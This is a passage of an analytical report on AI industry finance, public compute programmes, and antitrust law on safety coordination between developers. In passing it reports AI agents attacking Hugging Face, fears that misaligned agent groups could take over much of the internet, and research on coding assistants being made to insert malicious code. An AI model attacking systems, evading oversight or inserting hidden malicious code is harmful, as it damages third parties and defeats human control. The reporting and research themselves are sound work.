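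Several of Microsoft's rights still depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. Under the October terms, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once an independent panel confirmed an announcement of AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute it. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced another amendment, which removed this conflict over revenue. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever its technology achieves. Judgements about how powerful a model has become should be more reliable when billions of dollars do not depend on them.

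The April amendment also ended Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, although Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive one until 2032. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud company, including Amazon and Google (Quartz, 2026), but new products still normally appear on Microsoft's cloud first.

Microsoft still earns substantial revenue from OpenAI under the looser terms of their partnership. In the quarter to September 2026, OpenAI brought in $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. That was more than Microsoft earned from either Xbox or search and advertising, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Ámbito puts the revenue from OpenAI for the year to June 2026 at $24.1 billion, well above the total Microsoft had invested by the end of 2024. Microsoft has to cover the cost of building and running the data centres out of this revenue. It has not disclosed how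 much of the revenue comes from compute and how much from the revenue share.

Microsoft's exposure to OpenAI has grown too. OpenAI owed it $7.2 billion at the end of September 2026, up from $6 billion three months earlier. If OpenAI ran into financial trouble, Microsoft could lose the money it is owed, future sales and the value of its stake at the same time.

Chip makers have adopted the same approach. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in steps, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Two months later, Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft. Microsoft thus became an investor in and supplier to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

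When a supplier funds its own customer, sales are a poor guide to demand. A developer with $10 billion from a chip maker can order $10 billion of chips before its own customers have paid for anything. This may be a sensible way to finance a business that will later earn the money. If the business doesn't earn it, the supplier loses its investment just as orders fall, and other suppliers lose what they spent expanding to meet the same demand. Such a shared financial failure could also affect developers that had never taken a supplier's money.

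### Did the deals entrench large firms or create new ones?

Amazon argues that its investment in Anthropic helps "to spur entry and competition" (quoted in The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*). Amazon has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. A developer that cannot afford compute cannot compete at the frontier, and cloud companies were by far the largest source of both money and compute for OpenAI and Anthropic in the years the FTC studied. The CMA also accepted that such partnerships can bring new models to market faster.

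The argument that these partnerships entrench the large cloud companies is that the same few companies chose which developers to fund and then shared in their success. They could learn how to build competing models, sell their partners' models to their own cloud customers and make it expensive to leave. A start-up without such a partner had to rent compute from companies that owned part of its rivals.

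Later events count against the strongest version of this argument. Microsoft could not keep OpenAI dependent on it. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from Microsoft and outside investors in October 2024. It also found other suppliers and won back the right to sell anywhere. The two companies now compete for many of the same customers, and Ámbito reports that Microsoft's share of OpenAI is still shrinking. Anthropic avoided relying on a single supplier from early on. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA also found no material influence in Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral.

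But the developers that gained this freedom are among the strongest in the world. OpenAI could renegotiate because other suppliers badly wanted its business. A smaller developer might have had to accept the same contract, and start-ups that could not get chips in 2023 may have closed without being recorded in the official investigations. The investigations also have no comparison case, so nobody knows whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have found enough money elsewhere, or whether other developers would have taken their place.

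The deals probably reduced concentration among model developers while strengthening the companies that supply compute. When OpenAI and Anthropic spread their spending, much of it moved from one very large supplier to another. Using several suppliers protects them against an outage or a price rise at any one company, but it does little for developers that cannot make such large commitments. Some governments have responded by providing compute to researchers and smaller firms.

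A stake's effect on race pressure depends on how much the investor learns. Suppose, in the race model described earlier, that the investor is behind and enmity would be total without the stake. A 27% stake in the leader then lowers enmity from 1 to 0.73. At a gap of 0.3, the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 59%. If the investor also learns enough to narrow the gap to 0.2, the risk rises to 73%, slightly worse than with no partnership. The stake makes the race safer only if the knowledge the investor gains closes less than 27% of the gap. The FTC's documents show that investors wanted this knowledge and received some of it, but not how much it helped them catch up.

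## Statistics and surveys: who gains computing power from public and university partnerships

Universities cannot promise a cloud company billions of dollars in future orders, so they rarely get deals like those OpenAI and Anthropic made. Their researchers use chips their institutions own, borrow computing time from companies or apply to public programmes. The United States and the EU are now expanding those programmes, and private companies are supplying much of the hardware and money.

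### Who builds the models and who owns the chips

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities built one on their own and five with companies. The count comes from the research group Epoch AI, which picks models by hand for their performance, historical importance or citations, so it does not cover every model released.

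AI research began shifting to industry before today's public programmes started. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one industry co-author also rose, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

Since then, companies' share of the most influential papers seems to have fallen. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, industry produced 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024, while universities remained the largest source. One likely reason is that companies now disclose less about their work. In 2025, developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models.

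It is harder to tell whether companies and universities still write as many papers together. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied only papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. They counted 4,851 papers from universities and 1,425 from companies between 2022 and 2024, but they assigned each paper to its senior author's institution, so a paper by a Stanford professor and three Google engineers could count as purely academic.

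Ownership of compute is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The world total was equivalent to about 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, measured by calculations per second.

Owners often rent their chips to others, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier developers use, rather than how much they own. The central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 36% of the world total. Most AI compute therefore goes to other users, and a government with enough money could buy a good deal of it without outbidding OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers' share could grow much larger within a few years, which may make this harder.

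### What university researchers can reach

The typical academic AI researcher can use about four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, for a few days at a time. That estimate comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The survey found that 85% had no budget for renting cloud compute and that 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's chips at three out of five or lower.

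Khandelwal and colleagues shared the survey through social media, chat groups and word of mouth, so it has no response rate. People who were frustrated with their equipment may have been more likely to answer. But Hao and colleagues got a similar result from 229 first authors, who reported on 312 papers. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs. Hao and colleagues also recruited openly, through university mailing lists and social media, and paid $20 for each response.

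Published papers would have been a poor substitute for surveying researchers. Only about 17% of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected gave the number of GPUs used. Where they could compare a paper with its author's survey answer, 46% of authors had used more computing power than the paper stated, often for experiments that the paper left out.

Four GPUs are enough to adapt an existing model or study how it behaves, but training one from scratch is much harder. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four good data-centre GPUs would need 18 days to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and 170 days to train one with about seven billion. The largest models have around a trillion. Renting doesn't solve the problem, because a machine with eight such GPUs cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

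Researchers who cannot train models also cannot easily check claims about how to train them. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Three years passed before controlled experiments showed that many people had given one feature of its training too much credit for its success. Safety researchers face the same difficulty. A university group can test whether a finished model deceives its users, but it may have to train several versions to find out which step of training caused the deception.

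Some academics get around these limits by working with a company. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report from a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop, notes that joint projects and student internships can give academics access to company clusters with up to tens of thousands of GPUs. Researchers can also pay to send questions to a company's best models, but they cannot examine the models themselves. More compute would not change that, because the developer would have to release the model or let researchers inspect it.

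### The National AI Research Resource

The main US programme for academics is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF started as a pilot in January 2024. It combines public supercomputers with contributions from companies. According to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*, these companies include Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and IBM, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta provide access to models.

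Reviewers endorsed 50 projects in the first round, but NAIRR had room for only 35. According to the grant-listing site Granted AI, reviewers now consider applications every month, projects last 12 months, and researchers must produce open, publishable results. The publication rule matters for safety because it makes it harder for a supplier to suppress an unwelcome finding.

After two years, NAIRR had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. One team, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, showed that attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code into software that looked normal. This is useful safety research from a university that few people would expect to compete with a frontier developer. However, NSF chose the example, and nobody has published a comparison with similar teams that did not get access.

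When NSF announced a permanent operations centre, it reported that the number of projects had passed 800 by September 2026. The centre will train users, coordinate the suppliers and run the website where researchers apply. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $35 million.

Allen and Taufer, professors at public universities in Wyoming and Tennessee, question how widely such programmes spread compute. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of the users of NSF's shared national computers and accounted for about three-quarters of the computing time. Those universities also employ many of the people who need compute, so the allocation was not necessarily unfair, but the figures show that opening a programme to everyone is not enough to spread its use evenly. Professors with heavy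 teaching loads and no grant office have less time to apply.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is larger and gives companies a more central role. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up science with AI and double the productivity of American research. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, AMD, Amazon's cloud division and the cloud company CoreWeave. They had either answered a request for information or already had projects with the department, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025). The terms were flexible enough that one start-up, Radical AI, negotiated changes to fit its specialism, FedScoop reported.

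In March 2026 the department offered researchers $293 million in competitive funding and gave first-phase applicants about six weeks to apply. Allen and Taufer point out that such a short deadline favours institutions that already have partners and administrative staff. In July the department chose 278 projects. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a project led by Idaho National Laboratory that aims to halve the development time and running costs of nuclear reactors, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

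FedScoop (2026) reported that twenty federal agencies have together committed more than $5 billion, and the Department of Energy (2026) says partners have committed more than $800 million. A pledge of compute that would otherwise have stood idle may cost a partner much less than its stated value. The projects are only months old, so the number of awards does not yet show whether science has become more productive.

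### The EU's AI gigafactories

The EU wants up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres where European companies, researchers and public bodies could train and run advanced models. Public funding would be up to €10 billion, half from the EU and half from national governments, and the European Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. The EU could give four medium-sized sites up to €500 million each and three large ones up to €1 billion each, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website.

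Most of this money would buy computing time. The EU and the host country would commit to using part of each site for several years, which makes it easier for the private owners to raise the rest of the funding. According to guidance that the EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, issued before the call, an independent panel helps judge the bids and national governments have no say in choosing the winners. XYZ.pl's *Polska chce mieć gigafabrykę AI* reported that the criteria include technical quality, value for money and benefit to European AI, with extra points for European hardware and software.

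The programme has no winners yet. The call opened in July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported on 22 October that nobody had bid and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. Bidders often wait until the last weeks, so the lack of bids in October is weak evidence that they had lost interest. An earlier, non-binding round had drawn 76 proposals. The deadline has since moved to 30 December for large sites and, to give governments time to approve their budgets, to 4 February 2027 for medium-sized ones.

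Uncertain funding may be a bigger problem than lack of interest. Only about €1 billion of the EU's share is available now, according to Quartz (2026), and most of the rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028. A consortium that wants to borrow billions against promised public money therefore has good reason to check how secure that money is.

### How public and private compute compare

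One of NAIRR's contributors, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised it one million hours on H100 chips, enough to run about 114 chips for a year. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in its data, had 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could use up the gift in about an hour and 40 minutes. The gift is only a small part of NAIRR, but a hundred gifts of that size would last SpaceXAI about a week.

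| Who has the chips | Date | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey | April 2024 | 4, for a few days |
| Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR | Spread over one year | 114 |
| Planned medium-sized EU gigafactory, when complete | After 2030 | At least 75,000 newer chips |
| SpaceXAI | December 2025 | 615,000 H100-equivalents |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 1,743,000 H100-equivalents |

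The same gift is much larger by university standards. A million chip-hours is enough for almost 350 experiments that each use four chips for a month, far more than the typical academic in the survey could run. Public programmes can therefore greatly help research that needs tens or hundreds of chips, even though they cannot bring universities to the frontier.

The gigafactories are closer to the scale of a frontier developer. If the medium sites have 75,000 chips each and the large ones 100,000, all seven would have 600,000. If each of these newer chips does the work of three H100s, the seven sites together would have about as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. They would reach that level several years later, and many users would share the compute. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled during 2025.

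A European developer that used a gigafactory to reach the frontier would make capability less concentrated. It would also add a competitor to the race, which makes an accident more likely in most of the race models described earlier. Giving academics access to a few hundred chips would not add a competitor.

### Wider access or more business for the same suppliers?

Supporters of these partnerships can point to the hundreds of research teams that now have compute, while critics can point to the partnerships' reliance on chips from companies such as Nvidia. Nvidia chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. The Energy Department is building its Equinox and Solstice supercomputers with Nvidia and Oracle, and another, Lux, with AMD. The EU wants the gigafactories to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, but it has signed letters of intent with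 Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure chips for them.

Grant money can also go to model developers. NSF and the Energy Department have arranged for researchers to use commercial models through their grants, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025). The paper also recommends more shared GPU clusters and open models, which would make researchers less dependent on any one company.

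Public and university partnerships bring in too little revenue to strengthen suppliers much on their own. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, several times what European governments and the EU together plan to spend on gigafactories over many years. Suppliers may gain more from the habits these partnerships create, since a doctoral student who learns to program one company's chips will probably ask for the same chips in their first job.

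Companies' gains in data are harder to determine. A company whose engineers help a national laboratory adapt the company's model could learn which problems scientists most want to solve and where the model fails. That kind of knowledge passed between partners in the private cloud deals, but spending figures and project counts don't record it.

Public partnerships probably spread compute among researchers while leaving the market for chips and cloud services about as concentrated as before. How much they add to that concentration depends on the terms of each partnership. The Genesis agreements require anything partners produce for the programme to work on more than one company's hardware, which should make it easier to change suppliers if the department enforces the requirement.

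### Do suppliers shape what academics study?

A count of chips cannot show why a researcher chose one question over another. For example, a university group might receive free access to a company's model and then study how to make it more useful in chemistry. The statistics would be the same whether the company steered the group towards that topic or the group asked for the model because it already planned to work on chemistry.

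Hao and colleagues come closest to testing whether compute shapes research. They compared how many GPUs papers used across subject areas, research methods and types of institution. The only clear difference was that papers on the first stage of training used more GPUs. Papers on security used somewhat fewer, but that gap could easily be due to chance. They found no sign that a shortage of chips pushes researchers out of whole subject areas. But they studied mostly accepted papers, so they would have missed projects that researchers abandoned or never began for lack of compute.

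They also did not record who had supplied the chips, but they did look at funding. Only about 15% of all the papers named a type of funder. Of those, about 85% had government money and 29% had company money, with some receiving both. Authors with company funding may be more or less likely than others to disclose it.

More compute was associated with more citations, especially when Hao and colleagues measured computing power instead of the number of chips. They caution that well-equipped institutions also tend to have better-known researchers. A later study of language research, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), reached the more sceptical conclusion in its title. Citations are also a poor measure of influence over topics, since a company could steer a field towards work that many people cite.

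NAIRR's first round offers a better test. Reviewers approved of 50 projects, but only 35 got resources. Researchers could compare what the two groups went on to study and whether they published criticism of the companies that supply NAIRR. The comparison would be imperfect because the sample is small and NSF may have chosen the strongest 35. In later rounds, NSF could choose among equally good applicants by lottery to measure how access to compute changes research. If it also varied which company supplied the compute, it could measure whether the supplier matters.

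## Legal analysis: what competing AI developers may agree on

In the United States, rival developers do not need permission to cooperate on safety, but a federal agency, a state or a customer can sue them over an agreement after they make it. Customers who win receive three times their loss, so if an agreement cost customers $200 million, the companies could owe them $600 million. The companies' legal risk depends mainly on what they agree to do.

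### How courts sort agreements between rivals

Courts treat agreements to limit output, like agreements to fix prices, as illegal *per se*, but they weigh most other agreements under the rule of reason. A restriction that would be illegal alone can also be judged under the rule of reason if a legitimate joint project needs it. Suppose two developers test a model together and agree not to release it until the tests end. The delay serves the testing, so a court would probably weigh the two together. If the same companies agreed only to skip a generation of models, they would have no joint project to justify the delay, and a court could treat the agreement as illegal *per se*.

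Good intentions do not make a bare restriction like that lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. Holland & Knight also cite a 1990 case in which lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court condemned the boycott outright.

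The engineers' case is a problem for AI safety even under the rule of reason. Suppose a six-month delay costs customers $6 billion but lowers by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would cost the public $1 trillion. On average the public gains $10 billion, more than customers lose. But most of that gain goes to potential victims of the disaster, whether or not they buy AI products. A court that weighs only effects on competition may not count that gain.

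### Four safety agreements

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data about attacks | Usually lawful | Adding prices, customer lists or release plans |
| Joint testing | Rule of reason, usually favourable | Letting rivals see unreleased products |
| Common standard for releases | Rule of reason | Using the standard to shut out competitors |
| Pacing agreement | Possibly illegal *per se* | Fixing dates or amounts of compute with no joint project behind them |

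Even a technical warning can reveal commercially sensitive information. If a developer tells its rivals that its unreleased model can design a pathogen, the rivals also learn roughly how advanced the model is. Joint testing makes this problem worse. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, but according to the legal publication Lawfare, work on unreleased models and private safety research may face more legal uncertainty. Companies could reduce the risk by having an independent evaluator run the tests and share only the safety findings.

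Companies can also use a safety standard to exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan would face the same objection if it wrote tests that only its founders could afford or pass. The legal risk would be lower if outsiders helped write the tests and any developer could take them.

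Pacing agreements carry the most legal risk because they can look like limits on output. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Some proposals fall between the two. Developers could agree, for instance, that once a model can break into computer systems at a certain rate, it must pass specified safety tests before they train it further. This resembles a product standard, since a company whose model passes quickly can continue quickly. A shared ceiling on training compute looks more like a quota because it limits even the company with the best safety work.

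### What protection exists already

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to encourage joint research. The act requires courts to judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, so the $600 million in the earlier example would fall to $200 million.

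Joint safety research and testing fit this law fairly well, but a pacing agreement does not, because it needs to restrict research that the partners do outside the venture, and the act does not protect most such restrictions. Since 2004 the act has also protected organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in them. Duso and colleagues found evidence of collusion in their study of American ventures registered under the act, which suggests that registration does not guarantee harmless cooperation.

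The closest precedent for warnings about attacks is a policy statement on cybersecurity that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2014. They said that sharing technical information, such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq considers the statement a useful model for AI but notes that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate on pace, capabilities or release dates. Such a statement also describes only how the agencies intend to use their own powers. A court may find it persuasive, but it does not stop a customer from suing.

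Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a particular plan. In 2000 the department cleared a plan by an electric-power research institute to exchange cybersecurity information among energy companies. In 2020 it cleared one for drug companies to share information about factories that could make Covid antibodies. A letter covers only the plan the companies describe, and the department can change its mind. States and private plaintiffs can still sue.

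Until December 2024 companies could also consult general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the two agencies had published in 2000. The agencies normally did not challenge a collaboration if its members together had no more than 20% of the market. They also normally did not challenge joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. Three leading AI developers would probably have exceeded the 20% limit, but they might have qualified under the research test if enough strong rivals stayed outside the collaboration. As the International Center for Law & Economics points out, the safe harbour excluded agreements that were illegal *per se*, so it would not have protected a pacing agreement if a court put it in that category.

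When the agencies withdrew the guidelines, they told businesses to consult the statutes and past cases instead, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026). Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026, the agencies began a public inquiry into new guidance, a step that the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, called "timely and welcome".

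It is hard to write one rule for sharing every kind of information. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF recommends an expanded safe harbour for data that companies have aggregated, made anonymous or held back for a time. That makes sense for prices, since old averages are of little use to a cartel, but a warning about an attack on an AI model is most useful when it is new and specific. In September 2026 the Justice Department was still considering updated guidance, according to Mondaq.

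### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

A bill introduced in July 2026 would go much further than guidance. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, would create a new antitrust exemption for work on six risks:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea stealing, copying or using AI in a way that seriously threatens national security;
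- AI giving substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- AI disrupting critical infrastructure;
- AI becoming much harder for people to oversee, control or shut down;
- AI improving itself, or greatly helping to, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
- weak security that lets outsiders gain access and so creates such a risk, or that benefits one of the four countries.

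For these purposes, companies could exchange information and help each other with software, data, equipment or staff, which seems broad enough to cover joint testing. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. The bill would therefore cover many pacing agreements, but not one meant to give workers time to adjust to lost jobs.

Before starting a joint delay or limit, companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could begin the same day. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, and a smaller developer might therefore never learn that its largest competitors had agreed to limit their training.

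Companies that only share information would not have to give notice. The sponsors' fact sheet, published by Senator Adam Schiff's office as *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, describes this duty more broadly, as applying before any coordinated action.

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so companies could still be sued and would have to prove that they qualified. They would need to show that, more likely than not, they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. The bill allows an insubstantial part of the work to serve other purposes, but companies could still find it hard to prove the purpose of a pacing agreement. If three developers each saved $2 billion by postponing a training run, a plaintiff would argue that they postponed it to save money.

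The bill's protection for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. This restriction does not mention agreements to delay or limit AI. The omission probably wouldn't protect an ordinary price cartel, because a cartel does nothing to reduce a covered risk. The omission could matter if one company agreed to hold back its biology model and another its cybersecurity model. Each would then have one field to itself, and a court would have to decide whether safety was the agreement's only purpose.

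The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example by letting a Chinese developer take the lead. Companies might then owe no damages but have to end the agreement. The bill has no expiry date and doesn't require an independent evaluator to check whether a delay improved safety.

Senators also tried to pass an exemption through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always enacts. They had secured a narrow one earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An attempt to open debate on the Senate's version of the bill failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In early December, Congress had yet to release the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*), and the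 fate of the exemption remained unclear.

### The September 2026 dispute

Some employees of the companies supported pacing before their chief executives did. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. OpenAI had recently paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Altman said developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

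On 12 September, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these problems from them.

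His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic took the first step alone, and it raises little antitrust difficulty because a company can invite evaluators in without consulting its rivals. The second step, coordination between developers, raises the legal problem. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that developers might limit training compute, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. He wrote that some of this coordination would need government support, and in a footnote he mentioned mediation or antitrust waivers.

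Such limits may also be hard to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the arms-control treaty Amodei used as a model limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers. If companies can secretly evade a limit, it may hold back only those that obey it, which would make it less safe and harder to justify in court.

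*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. But two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day the company disclosed its safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Competition officials were unsympathetic to the request for a waiver. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning established companies would use the law to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested existing law was flexible enough and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Two Biden administration officials agreed that companies needed no exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws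 already covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's job, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, Mondaq reported.

These replies address shared warnings and joint tests better than they address a slowdown. Kanter distinguishes legitimate safety work from a cartel, but companies cannot tell from his distinction which of the two a pacing agreement would be. The scope of the request is also disputed. Amodei's supporters can point out that he asked for a narrow waiver, but according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), AI companies have sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

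Critics outside government suspected the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed its own way to structure safety talks. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new regulation would burden start-ups far more than Anthropic. That is a good reason to write open rules that cost little to comply with, but a company that wants protection from competition may still be right that its product is dangerous.

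On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' support as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

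The consumers may struggle to prove that an agreement existed. Support for a proposal does not commit a company to any particular limit, and OpenAI confirmed only joint work on safety. American law also generally protects companies that ask the government to change the rules, even if the change would hurt their competitors. Still, the lawsuit shows why friendly remarks from the Justice Department may not reassure a company's lawyers.

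A law that limited every developer's speed would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with each other. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's September essay called regulation the most effective method, but he also wanted companies to cooperate voluntarily because laws take time. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Legislation could also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement, though only in the countries that passed it.

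### The European Union

An American antitrust waiver would not protect developers from European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

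Unlike the carmakers' agreement, which held back a technology that would have reduced harm, a pacing agreement would hold back one that might cause harm. European law can take this difference into account, because it lets companies defend an agreement by showing that it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. The last condition would be hard to meet if every leading developer joined, but an agreement that left some out would do less to stop a race.

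Competition law is more lenient toward joint research. An EU regulation automatically exempts many research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, unless the agreements limit output or stop the partners from doing independent research in other fields. Above 25%, companies must judge for themselves whether their agreement is lawful, though they can ask the European Commission for informal guidance on new questions.

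### Does fear of the law prevent safety work?

Supporters of an exemption say that legal uncertainty keeps companies from working together. Felstead says only that it may, while Senator Adam Schiff's office states it as fact but names no project that a company abandoned. Google is listed as a supporter of the bill, which shows that a large developer wants more protection, but not that the lack of it has kept Google from working with other companies.

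Companies' conduct is evidence against the claim as it applies to sharing warnings and joint testing. Frontier developers agreed to share information in March 2025, after the agencies had withdrawn the old guidelines and without a special exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models later that year. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

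The law may limit cooperation between AI developers in ways that a list of partnerships would not show. A lawyer may remove the most useful details from a warning, or advise against a joint test before anyone proposes it publicly. The effect could be greatest at small developers, which have fewer lawyers and could be ruined by a lawsuit that Google would survive.

The claim is more convincing for pacing agreements. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, discusses Anthropic's suggestion of a coordinated, verified pause and warns that antitrust law might prevent it. Companies face a real legal risk, but they also have commercial reasons not to slow down, as the race models show. An antitrust exemption would remove only the legal obstacle. A company can already slow down on its own, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, but it risks falling behind rivals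 that don't.

Companies could provide better evidence by publishing examples of safety projects that their lawyers rejected, or by asking the Justice Department to review a specific pacing plan. If Congress passes an exemption, researchers could compare how many warnings developers share, and how quickly, before and after it takes effect. They would need to allow for the growing number of attacks, which would probably increase sharing with or without the exemption.

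## Case reports: sharing threat information and testing each other's models

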